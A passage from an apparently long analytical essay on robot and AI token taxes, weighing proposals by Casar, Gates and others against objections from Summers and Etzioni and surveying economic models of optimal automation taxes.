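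Other supporters have proposed different rates. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested 3% of the revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10% on his company's tokens. The investor Mark Cuban wants a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. The labour-law blog OnLabor reported that executives at the investment firm Bridgewater also support a token tax.

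Two candidates in the 2026 elections proposed taxes of "a fraction of a cent", Tom Steyer in California on each unit of data and Mallory McMorrow in Michigan on each token. Even a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 to the 68-cent price of a million tokens. To match a 3% tax, the charge would have to be about two millionths of a cent per token.

### Taxing keystrokes

Etzioni argued in GeekWire that a token tax, like a tax on keystrokes, "measures effort, not displacement". He imagined a high school class that uses tokens continuously while an AI tutor teaches it calculus, and a model that uses relatively few tokens to replace a 40-person customer centre.

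Suppose 30 students each spend an hour with the tutor on 180 school days, and each session uses 100,000 tokens. The class uses 540 million tokens a year, which cost $367 at the September price. The customer centre's program answers 400,000 enquiries a year, as in the earlier example. If it processes 50,000 tokens for each, because it rereads its instructions and the whole conversation before every reply, it uses 20 billion tokens a year, which cost $13,600.

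On these assumptions, the customer centre uses 37 times as many tokens as the class. The class would use more only if the program could handle an enquiry in fewer than 1,350 tokens, or about 1,000 words, including everything it reads. Etzioni's comparison is therefore doubtful for a single class, but his conclusion still holds, because 37 such classes, which have put nobody out of work, would owe as much tax as the firm that replaced 40 clerks.

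The tax would also recover very little of the lost revenue. The government loses $306,000 a year in payroll tax on the 40 clerks, and a 3% tax on the program's tokens would raise $408. Weinberg chose 10% because it is roughly what employers pay in payroll tax, but his rate would raise only $1,360. Both amounts are small because the token bill is far smaller than the wages it replaces.

Casar's revenue measure does better. In the earlier example, the firm bought a finished AI service for $500,000, so the 3% tax would be $15,000 if the law covers the seller. A seller that builds its service on another company's model might argue that it isn't covered. Casar's office expects the tax to save some jobs by helping to offset the tax break for automation, but $15,000 is about a tenth of the employer's payroll tax on 40 clerks. Even if the seller passed on the whole tax, the firm would save more than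 $1.6 million a year by replacing them.

An exemption could protect the class fairly easily. Many schools can already buy goods free of state sales tax in the US by giving the seller a certificate, and AI companies could treat school accounts the same way. The exemption would not help a student who uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

Setting different rates for different uses is much harder, because the invoice doesn't show what the tokens were for. The tax authority would have to read the customer's requests or trust the customer's description of them. Casar's bill has this problem with downloadable models, since a company that runs one owes the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would have to distinguish replacing workers from helping them, which is much the same distinction Summers thought they could not make.

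Supporters also disagree about whom to exempt. Steyer would tax large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings Institution article, would instead tax consumer chatbots and exempt AI used in manufacturing or research, so that the tax does not accumulate as businesses sell to one another. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same rule. Under it, the student with a tutor at home would pay and the customer centre would not. The rule suits economists who want to tax consumption as wages shrink, but it is nearly the opposite of what Gates wants.

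Casar's bill partly answers Etzioni's objection by linking the tax rate to unemployment, so the token count does not have to measure displacement. When U-4 rises above 5%, all covered companies pay a higher rate, whichever firms cut the jobs. But U-4 rises in any recession, including one unrelated to AI. It would also miss a graduate who works in a café because nobody advertised an office job, and Etzioni thinks most of the damage is occurring in jobs that are never posted.

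### Falling prices

Etzioni's second argument is that a token tax would tie the safety net "to a number that falls every year while displacement rises". He cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the price of a given level of performance at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and seven cents in October 2024. The research group Epoch AI lists the same two prices, the first for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the second for a small Google model that scored higher on the same general-knowledge test.

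These figures track the lowest price for a fixed level of ability. Customers keep moving to better models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly. According to Ramp, the price US businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Another index, from the data company Silicon Data, fell 53%, from about $2.07 in May to 97 cents at the end of August, according to Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May*.

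| Price per million tokens | Amount of a 3% tax | A 10-cent charge as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 (GPT-3.5 level, November 2022) | 60 cents | 0.5% |
| $0.07 (GPT-3.5 level, October 2024) | 0.2 cents | 143% |
| $1.15 (average paid by US firms, March 2026) | 3.5 cents | 8.7% |
| $0.68 (average paid by US firms, September 2026) | 2.0 cents | 14.7% |

As token prices fall, a percentage tax falls with them, while a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price and can eventually exceed it. A fixed charge is also a larger share of the price for cheaper models. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. A charge of 50 cents, the ceiling of Cuban's proposal, would be two and a half times that price, but only a tenth of the price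 of a model that cost $5. Congress could lower the charge as prices fell, but it would then collect less on each token, as it would with a percentage tax.

Etzioni's argument leaves out how many tokens people buy. The revenue from a percentage tax depends on total spending, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens bought. The price fell by 41% between March and September, so purchases had to grow by 69% to keep spending level. If they grew faster, the tax would have raised more money despite the lower price.

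The evidence on spending is mixed. OpenAI's business revenue rose 32% from June to July, though Roytburg suggests that much of the increase came from gaining market share. The top 1% of spenders on Ramp, who account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month. A 3% tax on that spending would be $2,592 a year per employee, about two thirds of the employer's payroll tax on a $50,000 wage.

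Etzioni's point is stronger when applied to a single workplace. As tokens get cheaper, the tax on the customer centre's program falls, but the 40 clerks are still out of work. Total revenue can still rise because more firms use AI, while the government collects less for each job that AI replaces.

A 3% tax would also replace little payroll tax unless AI sales were very large. On 22 October 2026 the leading models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, processed about 28 trillion tokens, according to The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026). Those tokens were worth $32 million at list prices, so a 3% tax would have raised $960,000 that day, or about $350 million a year at the same rate of sales. Bloomberg Government cites an official estimate that US payroll taxes will bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026. To raise 1% of that, a 3% tax would need $600 billion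 of taxable AI sales a year.

Congress could choose a higher rate, but the Tax Policy Center points out that the goals of slowing AI and raising money conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Casar's starting rates are of the second kind, if AI sales grow large enough.

### Models on laptops and foreign servers

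Etzioni also wrote that "you can't collect it", both because models now run on laptops and phones and because they run on servers in countries that would not sign up to the tax.

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, for anyone to download. A firm that runs such a model on its own computers buys no tokens, so it has no bill to tax. Small downloadable models lag behind the best ones but can do a lot of routine work. In Epoch AI's data, a Meta model with eight billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop, had overtaken GPT-3.5 on the general-knowledge test by July 2024, 20 months after GPT-3.5 came out. If such a model is good enough to answer customers' emails, the customer centre could avoid the tax entirely.

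Irwin and colleagues accept that they have not solved this problem. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware that can report how a firm uses them. That might work for a company with its own data centre, but it would be very intrusive to apply to laptops. Casar's bill instead makes the firm that runs the model liable. Tax authorities would then have to rely on firms to report that they used the model to cut workforce costs, and would have to value tokens that were never sold.

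The amount of revenue lost to firms running their own models would depend on the tax rate. These firms have to pay for computers, electricity and staff. A firm would be unlikely to take on those costs to avoid a 3% tax that adds two cents per million tokens, but it might to avoid a 50-cent charge. Large firms could run their own models most easily because they can spread the costs over more use, so a high token tax could favour them over small competitors.

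Governments have more experience taxing sellers abroad. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, and many require foreign companies to charge it on digital services based on the customer's location. If the seller doesn't charge the tax, a business customer often has to pay it directly. A token tax could work the same way. The question of where a sale of tokens takes place already arises under US state sales taxes, though the rules vary by state, according to TaxProf Blog. A foreign company with no US staff or assets could still refuse to register, and a US consumer could buy from it without reporting the purchase.

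### Taxing production or taxing use

Etzioni's warning about foreign models resembles Summers's 2017 objection that a robot tax would push production abroad. Etzioni wrote that every dollar of token tax "makes a Chinese model look cheaper", so the US would slow itself down but not China. Both warnings assume that the tax would not cover what comes from abroad. That depends on whether the government taxes AI where companies produce it or where customers use it.

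| Who uses the model, and where it runs | US tax on production | US tax on use |
|---|---|---|
| US customer, US data centre | Taxed | Taxed |
| US customer, foreign data centre | Not taxed | Taxed, if the seller or customer complies |
| Foreign customer, US data centre | Taxed | Not taxed |
| US firm running a downloaded model itself | Taxed only if the law treats the firm as a producer | Taxed, if the firm reports it |

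A serious objection to a tax on production is that an American company would pay on everything it made in the US while a Chinese company would pay nothing, and the American company could avoid the tax by moving its computers abroad. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes a similar warning from the Tax Foundation that two Senate proposals to end the write-off for US data centres could drive investment overseas.

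A tax on use removes most of that advantage. An American customer would pay the same percentage on an American model as on a Chinese one, wherever the computers were. Irwin and colleagues favour taxing use partly for this reason and partly because it would raise revenue for countries without AI companies of their own. Those countries might have trouble keeping the tax, however. The US threatened European governments with tariffs when they taxed the local sales of American internet companies.

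An American firm can download a Chinese model and run it on an American cloud service, where the cloud company can count its tokens as easily as those of an American model. Casar's bill would tax the firm using the model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs. The bill is less clear about direct sales from abroad. Casar's office describes a tax on companies that sell AI but does not say whether a Chinese company with American customers would owe it.

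Summers's warning still partly applies to a tax on use, because a business can import finished work instead of tokens. The retailer could close its American customer centre and hire a company in the Philippines that answers the same emails with untaxed AI. The retailer would use no tokens in the US, and the 40 clerks would still lose their jobs. To prevent this, the government would have to tax imported services according to how much AI went into them, which it could hardly measure. A tax on consumers' own use avoids the problem, since people would rarely move abroad to escape it, but it would not cover the customer centre.

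Ramp's data suggest that few American firms had switched to Chinese models by September 2026. Roytburg reports that only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models. That figure could be too low, because Ramp tracks spending and a firm can download a model for free. It also counts firms rather than tokens, so it would not show whether a few heavy users had switched. Enterprise DNA attributed the summer's fall in Silicon Data's index to cheaper downloadable models, which suggests that these models were already pushing prices down.

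Firms respond to price, but existing price differences are much larger than a 3% tax. In September, customers paid Anthropic an average of 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents. OpenAI was gaining share, yet many firms paid nearly double for Anthropic's models. Friar also said that GPT-5.6 Luna had become cheaper than some Chinese downloadable models. A 3% tax would add about half a cent to Luna's 20-cent input price, too little to move many customers to Chinese models. A 50-cent charge would raise that price to 70 cents. If Chinese models escaped the charge, Etzioni's warning would be much harder to dismiss.

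## Whether a robot tax makes society poorer

Summers objected to the robot tax partly because a robot is hard to define, but more basically because he thought society should make total output as large as possible and then redistribute it. In his 2017 column, he imagined that 50 people could build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building them.

### Fifty people doing the work of a hundred

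If everyone in the example earns $50,000 a year and the robots wear out after a year, the robots cost $2.5 million and replace $5 million of labour. The workers become cheaper only if the tax exceeds 100% of the robots' cost. A 5% tax adds $125,000, so the firm still saves $2,375,000 by buying the robots.

A tax above 100% would also raise no money, because nobody would buy the robots. Gates wanted to raise revenue and slow adoption only "somewhat", so the example is an argument against a much heavier tax than the one he proposed. A moderate tax stops only machines that barely pay for themselves, and society loses little without them.

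The table applies several tax rates to 50 hypothetical machines, each of which does as much work as 100 people do in a year. The first machine takes 50 people one year to build, the second takes 51, and so on up to 99. Without a tax, firms buy all 50, which frees 1,275 people for other work.

| Tax on the machine's cost | Machines firms no longer buy | Output lost, in people's work | Share of the total gain lost | Revenue, in people's pay |
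|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 167 |
| 10% | 9 | 45 | 3.5% | 287 |
| 20% | 16 | 136 | 10.7% | 452 |
| 50% | 33 | 561 | 44% | 493 |
| Just over 100% | 50 | 1,275 | 100% | 0 |

The loss grows much faster than the tax rate. Doubling the rate from 5% to 10% multiplies the loss by four and a half, while revenue rises by only about 70%. The exact figures depend on costs being spread evenly. If many machines were close to breaking even, a 5% tax would stop more of them.

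In Summers's example, the robots make extra output possible, but whether society gets it depends on what the 100 displaced workers do next. Suppose the 50 robot builders leave other jobs to build the robots. If all 100 displaced workers find equally productive work, society gains the output of 50 people. If only 50 do, they make up for the work the builders left, and output stays the same. If fewer than 50 do, output falls.

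The margin is much thinner for the machines that a 5% tax would stop. If a machine takes 97 people to build, 97 of the 100 workers it displaces have to find equally productive work before output rises. Suppose the machine lasts five years and each displaced worker spends six months looking for a job. The workers lose 10% of their working time, more than three times what the machine saves, so a small tax that stopped it would raise output. This calculation gives no value to an unemployed person's free time. Summers's robots, however, save so much labour that they would still be worth having after the same delay.

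The example also leaves out who receives the gain. The firm saves $2.5 million, while the displaced workers lose $5 million in wages until they find other jobs. Summers assumed that the government would compensate them, and much of the economic research since then is about what happens when it can't fully compensate them.

### The benefits that inventors do not collect

Summers's argument for subsidising new machines depends on innovators keeping little of the benefit once competitors copy them. His examples of better products were driverless cars, which he expected to be safer than human drivers, and robots that already helped surgeons do some operations better than they could alone.

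Suppose a company could develop a better packing robot for $30 million. The robot would be worth $100 million to warehouses and their customers, but rivals would soon copy it, so the company would earn only $25 million. The company therefore wouldn't develop it, and society would miss out on a net gain of $70 million. A subsidy of slightly more than $5 million would make the robot worth developing, while a tax on robots would reduce the company's expected earnings further.

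This is a good argument for subsidising invention, but a weaker one for leaving every machine untaxed. A warehouse that buys a standard robot arm teaches its competitors very little. A government can subsidise research directly, as the US already does through its research tax credit, and still tax the finished machines. The tax would discourage some invention by reducing sales, so the subsidy might have to be larger.

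New machines can also harm people who neither make nor buy them. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), describes an argument by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that a company developing a labour-saving machine ignores its effect on other workers' wages. If compensating those workers later is costly, a tax on such machines can help by encouraging companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. This no longer helps once machines have made most labour nearly worthless. The effect on wages is a reason for a tax, whereas Summers's spillover is a reason for a subsidy, and neither argument establishes which is larger.

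### Why economic theory favours untaxed machines

A famous theorem, published by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971, supports Summers's advice to enlarge output first. According to the theorem, a government should preserve production efficiency even if it has to raise money through taxes that distort people's choices. Production is efficient when no more of any good can be made without making less of another. To preserve this efficiency, the government should tax what people earn and buy for themselves, but not what firms buy to produce other things, such as factory robots.

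Suppose a robot tax leads a warehouse to keep 100 packers when 97 people could build machines to do the same work. The tax helps the packers but wastes the work of three people. The government could instead drop the tax, let the warehouse buy the machines, and tax the engineers who benefit to subsidise the pay of people with packers' skills. This could leave everyone as well off as under the robot tax, with the output of three more people to share.

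This alternative requires a different tax rate for each kind of labour. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017) that the theorem needs enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. In their setting, the government would have to tax a packer and an engineer differently even if they earned the same income. The theorem also assumes competitive markets, in which nobody spends months looking for a job, and that no firm keeps untaxed profits above a normal return.

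In practice, income taxes depend mostly on how much people earn, not on what kind of work they do, but that alone doesn't justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that it can still be best to keep production efficient under a single income tax if workers differ only in how much they produce. An engineer's work is then worth that of, say, two and a half packers whatever machines the firm buys, so a robot tax cannot narrow the gap between their wages. There is a case for a robot tax when machines replace some workers and make others more valuable.

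### A government that cannot tell workers apart

Rebelo and colleagues built a model with this feature. They call every machine or program that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine workers a robot. In the simplest version, a robot and a routine worker are equally productive, so firms pay routine workers exactly what a robot costs, including tax:

routine wage = (1 + robot tax rate) × cost of a robot

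If a robot that does one worker's job costs $40,000 a year, the worker's wage is also $40,000, and a 5% tax on the robot raises it to $42,000. If the cost of the robot halves, the wage falls to $21,000 even with the tax. Other workers earn more as robots get cheaper. Under the current US tax system, total output in the model keeps rising while the consumption of routine workers, whom robots replace, falls towards zero.

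The government in the model wants to help routine workers, but it sees only people's incomes. Suppose a packer earns $800 a week by working 40 hours at $20 an hour. If the government pays a generous benefit to people who earn $800 a week, an engineer who earns $50 an hour can qualify by working only 16 hours. Some engineers will do that, which limits how generous the benefit can be.

A robot tax raises the packer's wage and lowers the engineer's. If the wages become $21 and $48 an hour, the packer earns $840 a week and the engineer has to work 17.5 hours to match it. The engineer then has less reason to cut back, so the government can help packers more. A small tax reduces output very little, since it stops only machines that are barely profitable, but it still helps with redistribution, so some tax is better than none.

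Rebelo and colleagues then let people choose a permanent occupation before they start work. They fitted the model to changes in US wages and occupations, and calculated the best tax on robots for each decade. It is 5.1% in the decade starting in 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. These figures, from a 2020 revision, are total tax rates, so the 5.1% should be compared with the existing rate, which the revision puts at 1.8%.

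After three decades the best robot tax rate is zero, because the workers who had already chosen routine jobs when the plan began have retired. Younger people can still choose a different career, and too much help for routine workers would encourage them to enter occupations that robots are taking over. The journal version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Gates told Axios he wanted to protect older factory staff who can't realistically change careers, who are much the same group as the workers already in routine jobs when the plan began.

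A temporary robot tax would need a credible end date, but governments would find it hard to keep to one. Every later decade would again have workers stuck in routine jobs, and the government could help them by extending the tax. If young people expected an extension, fewer would train for other work.

The model does not support Gates's argument about lost revenue. In the model, automation raises both output and total tax revenue, so the government does not need to replace the taxes that routine workers used to pay. A robot tax is worthwhile in the model only because it reduces wage inequality.

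### Robots and imports in the same model

Summers's phrase "protectionism against progress" compares robots to imports, and Costinot and Werning (2022) accept that comparison in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. In their model, a new technology can be either a cheaper way to make robots or an opportunity to trade with China. They find that the government should tax neither robots nor trade if it can compensate everyone who loses out without distorting the economy, but should tax both a little if its only other tool is an income tax that treats all occupations alike.

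They asked whether the government would have money left over if it put a small tax on robots and changed the income tax to keep people at every income level as well off as before. The answer depends mostly on how much robots change the wages of low earners relative to high earners, so they could use existing estimates of that effect without modelling how factories work. They also did not have to decide how much the government should care about inequality.

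The best tax came to between 3.78% and 6.42% on robots, and between 0.02% and 0.12% on Chinese imports. Robots and imports had changed wages by similar amounts, but robots made up a much smaller part of the US economy. A robot tax could therefore influence wages while distorting less activity. Summers was right that the two cases are alike, but the best tax is above zero in both.

The estimates have changed between drafts. In *Should we tax robots?*, an article for the MIT news office, Dizikes (2022) gave a range of 1% to 3.7% for robots, the same range as in Costinot and Werning's 2018 draft. All these rates are modest, and Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

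Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may fall as robots improve, even while inequality rises. Costinot explained that in an economy already full of robots, one more robot matters less for inequality. Costinot and Werning came much closer to Summers's view in their 2018 work, where they showed that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government's tax tools are limited. Their small tax is a way to manage the new technology, and society would still be worse off without that technology.

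Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, is more sceptical. He found that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. Rebelo and colleagues describe the 2018 version of his model as having three groups of workers: routine workers, people in non-routine office and professional jobs, and people in non-routine manual jobs. A tax that raises routine workers' pay can narrow the gap with the higher-paid group and widen the gap with the lower-paid group, so it can increase or reduce inequality.

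Most of the improvement in Thuemmel's model comes from adjusting the income tax. After that, the government gains almost nothing by taxing robots differently from other equipment. This makes Summers's problem of definition more serious, since a government would have to separate robots from other machines for very little benefit. In the economist Koizumi's model, the best policy avoids this problem by taxing all the goods that firms use in production at a single rate.

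All these arguments about wage inequality assume that machines mainly replace lower-paid workers and help higher-paid ones. Gates now expects AI to affect office work first. If it mostly replaced well-paid analysts and programmers, taxing it would protect their wages relative to those of cleaners and cooks, so the same reasoning would favour subsidising AI.

### Workers who cannot borrow until they find another job

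A different argument holds even if the government does not care about inequality. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from the facts that displaced workers take a long time to move into other occupations and can borrow very little while they do so.

Suppose automation cuts a worker's income from $50,000 to $30,000 for several years before it recovers. The worker can't borrow against the later income, so an extra dollar now is worth much more to them than a dollar in five years. A firm deciding whether to automate compares present and future profits using the market interest rate and ignores the worker's shortage of cash, so it automates too quickly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gates made the more general point that companies were responding to market incentives that might conflict with what was best for society.

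A tax delays some automation, which keeps wages higher in the years when displaced workers most need the money. The best tax in the model starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade, and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With this tax, half of the automation is complete after 22 years instead of 16. Of the four models, this one comes closest to Gates's 2017 hope of slowing adoption to give people time to adjust.

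The overall benefit is small. Beraja and Zorzi measure it by the permanent percentage increase in spending that would benefit people as much. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and future generations lose 0.08%. The average gain for society is 0.20%, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. An earlier draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put the gain at 4%, or $2,000 a year for the same person.

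In theory, the tax can leave nobody worse off if the government also runs programmes that help people change jobs. But other workers lose in the detailed version, which shows how hard that is to achieve. Cash payments could help displaced workers as much as the tax would, but they would cost about $20,000 for the average worker displaced by automation. The total would be far more than the US spends on its programme for workers displaced by trade.

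Better compensation does not necessarily remove the case for a tax. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) modelled a government that could make its assistance programmes more generous during the transition, and still found that it should tax new technologies in the short run. Summers treated compensation as an alternative to the tax, but in their model the government uses both.

### Why the recommended taxes are small

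| Model | How the tax helps | Best tax on robots or automation | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Narrows the wage gap, so the government can help routine workers more | 5.1% at first | Zero after three decades |
| Costinot and Werning | Narrows wage gaps that an income tax cannot reach | 3.78% to 6.42% | May fall as robots improve |
| Thuemmel | Narrows wage gaps | A subsidy when robots are expensive, a tax when they are cheap | Adds almost nothing once the income tax is adjusted |
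| Beraja and Zorzi | Raises displaced workers' incomes while they can't borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% | Roughly zero by year 25 |

The best robot taxes in these models are small partly because an income tax does most of the redistribution, leaving the robot tax to do the rest. The damage from the robot tax also grows faster than its rate, as in the example with 50 machines, so raising the rate soon does more harm than good. The taxes are temporary in two of the models because the people they protect eventually retire or find other work.

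Gates's proposal to charge a robot the same payroll tax as a worker would cost considerably more than a 5% tax. On a machine that costs $50,000 a year, a 5% tax is $2,500. Matching the employer's half of the payroll tax on a $50,000 wage would cost $3,825 (7.65%), and matching both halves would cost $7,650 (15.3%). The highest rate in the four models is 7%, so they give some support to the smaller payroll charge and very little to the larger one. South Korea's cut in its tax credit was smaller than either payroll charge.

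In one other model, a robot tax permanently raises output per person, though it cannot produce lasting growth. *Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* (2022) studies an economy in which people save only from wages. When robots push wages down, people save less and firms have less to invest, so a robot tax can eventually make everyone richer. The result disappears if people also save from profits and dividends, as owners of robots presumably would, so it is weak evidence against Summers.

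### If machines end up doing most of the work

The models above concern an economy in which most people still work. Korinek and Lockwood consider what a government should tax if AI becomes able to do nearly all paid work. They divide this change into two stages. In the first, labour matters less and less, but people still own the machines and consume what the machines produce. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of the economy's resources for their own purposes.

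The first stage gives Gates's worry about revenue a precise form. If *s* is labour's share of total income and *e* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their pay after tax, the most that taxes on labour can raise is this share of output:

*s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

If *e* is 0.5 and labour receives two thirds of income, the maximum is half of output. If labour's share falls to a fifth, the maximum falls to about 18%, and it approaches zero as labour's share does. Labour taxes could still bring in more dollars than today if the economy grew enough. But Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to need new sources of revenue, because inequality would also be greater.

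They would get most of the money from a tax on consumption. Whoever receives the income from a robot eventually spends it, so this tax still raises money when wages disappear. A constant consumption tax of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on both wages and the wealth people already own, and it doesn't discourage anyone from buying a machine. To raise all current US tax revenue this way, governments would need a rate of about 37.5%.

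In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax robot services sold to consumers but not the robots that firms use in production. A household would pay tax when it hired a robot to clean the house, while a factory could use the same robot untaxed. This follows Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem, but it would not tax the factory robot that Gates described to Quartz. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on machines as a second choice if evasion or administrative costs keep consumption taxes too low.

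Their advice is about how to raise money, and it deliberately leaves out taxes meant to influence which machines companies develop. In their formal model, workers differ only in how much they produce, so a tax on machines can't change one worker's wage relative to another's. Changing relative wages was the main reason for a robot tax in three of the four models, and they have not shown that this reason is wrong. It matters more before the first stage is complete, while many people still depend on wages.

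Their advice reverses in the second stage. If AI companies more or less run themselves and reinvest almost everything in data centres and power plants, people consume little of what the machines produce, so a consumption tax collects little. The government then has to tax the machines or the capital behind them, including robots that belong to AI systems.

Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. If the government takes more, people can consume more now, but the forest grows more slowly. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%. It rises to about 11% in one version with fast growth and people who are less willing to wait to consume. The tax is meant to give people a share of the output, and by then few human jobs would be left to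 protect.

Korinek and Lockwood disclosed in their summary for Brookings that Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which would benefit if governments left AI used in production untaxed. They said the company had no input into the analysis.

### Shiller's case for a moderate tax

The Yale economist Robert Shiller defended the robot tax within weeks of Summers's column. In *Taxing The Robots?*, Shiller (2017) supported a moderate, perhaps temporary, tax to pay for wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. He argued that losing work harms others besides the worker. He cited the economist Edmund Phelps, who wrote that people need a "place in society" and that a whole community may suffer when many of its members can't support a family.

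Shiller compared the robot tax to the tax on alcohol. The US banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, failed to stop people drinking, and then taxed it as a milder way to discourage them. A tax suits this kind of harm if the government can estimate its size, but Shiller did not estimate the harm from a lost job. His comparison also has a weakness, because almost every drink carries some risk, while a robot that fills a job nobody wants may do no harm.

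Shiller also relied on a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey on how to raise tax revenue with the least distortion. Since every practical tax discourages something, he took Ramsey's work as a reason to tax many activities instead of presuming that most should go untaxed. But the Diamond-Mirrlees theorem counters this argument when the activity is production, because a government can tax the goods that come out of a factory without taxing the machines inside it. Ramsey's argument is therefore a stronger case for taxing a household's robot than a warehouse's.

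Shiller's best argument was political. Summers's plan requires a government to collect enough from the winners every year to compensate the losers. Shiller thought that steeper income taxes and a basic income lacked broad support, and noted that governments usually raise taxes on high incomes in wartime and later undo the increases. People might accept a robot tax for longer because it doesn't seem to punish success. If he is right, a slightly wasteful tax that lasts could help displaced workers more than an efficient one that voters repeal. But a tax popular enough to last may also be hard to end, and Rebelo and colleagues found that a robot tax should eventually end.

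### The price of keeping people employed

Gates answered the objection about output by saying that the value of work justifies "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed", as Pringle quoted him. Gates did not say how large that value is, but the earlier example of a $50,000 worker shows how large it would have to be to justify the inefficiency.

With a yearly robot tax of $7,650, the firm keeps the worker only if the robot would have saved it less than that. If the worker could have found an equally productive job elsewhere, each job the tax protects costs society up to $7,650 a year in lost savings. The average is about half of that if the savings are spread evenly between zero and $7,650. For the $52,000 robot, the cost is $1,825 a year. Gates's reply succeeds if keeping the job is worth at least that much on top of what the worker produces.

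Gates's reply is much stronger if the displaced worker would otherwise stay unemployed, because society then loses the worker's output and may gain little or nothing from the robot. How often this happens depends on how automation affects employment, and Gates's reply relies on his expectation that AI will leave displaced workers with few other jobs to move into.

A worker's attachment to a job does not by itself justify a robot tax. Someone who would give up $2,000 a year to keep a job could, in principle, accept a pay cut and become cheaper than the $52,000 robot. Minimum wages and company pay scales often prevent that, but where they don't, the worker can protect the job without a tax. Korinek and Lockwood make a similar point about benefits that people receive only if they work. Citing research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, they say this requirement makes sense only if work does some good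 that people don't take into account when they decide whether to work. Work might help hold a community together, keep politics stable, or give people's days a structure whose value they underestimate.

Gates's reply depends on benefits of this kind, and Shiller's argument about communities describes a plausible one. The argument is strongest for a town that depends on a single factory, where many people would lose their jobs at once. If work were valuable in general, that would justify subsidising jobs everywhere, but a robot tax protects only those that a machine could do slightly more cheaply. Etzioni complained in GeekWire that reserving jobs for people who can't find others makes services more expensive, but the robot tax he supports would also raise prices for customers whenever it kept a worker in place.

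Faster innovation makes society richer, as Gates said, but it also raises the cost of keeping each job. The $52,000 robot saves its owner $1,825 a year, while the $20,000 robot saves $33,825. In the earlier customer-service example, a $500,000 AI service replaces 40 clerks who cost $2,153,000, saving $41,325 per job. To keep those clerks employed, the government would have to tax the service at more than 330% of its price. That is more than three times the 100% rate in Summers's example, so his warning about lost output fully applies. A 5% tax would raise $25,000 and barely reduce output, but the clerks would still lose their jobs.

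## What is known about automation, tax breaks and jobs

Gates's case for the tax depends on automation leaving people with less work or worse work, and Summers and Etzioni both accepted that it was doing so. Other economists doubted this in 2017, and they still disagree about AI in 2026. Even if automation does harm workers, a tax on machines might not save jobs, because a firm that gets cheaper machines may hire people as well as dismiss them. Much of the evidence on how the price of machines affects jobs comes from American tax breaks for equipment.

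### Doubts about the diagnosis in 2017

Eight days after Quartz published its interview with Gates, James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, replied in *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs* (Bessen and Cianciolo, 2017). He argued that computers were raising employment in most industries, so a robot tax would slow job growth.

His explanation was that when machines reduce the labour needed to make a product, its price falls and people buy more of it. Employment rises if sales grow faster than the labour per item shrinks. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew. Cloth had been so expensive that a typical person owned one set of clothes, so people bought much more as prices fell. Once they had plenty of clothes, lower prices no longer increased sales much,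 and automation began to cut jobs. US cotton textile employment has fallen from 400,000 to 16,000.

By Bessen's figures, the average American bought ten times as much cloth in 1910 as in 1810, but a yard took only a fiftieth of the labour to make. If the population had stayed constant, four fifths of the jobs would have gone. Textile employment grew largely because there were about 13 times as many Americans to clothe.

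In his example of bank tellers, a smaller rise in demand was enough to preserve jobs. Cash machines reduced the staff of an average urban branch from 20 to 13, so banks needed 54% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened so many that teller employment grew by 2% a year after 2000.

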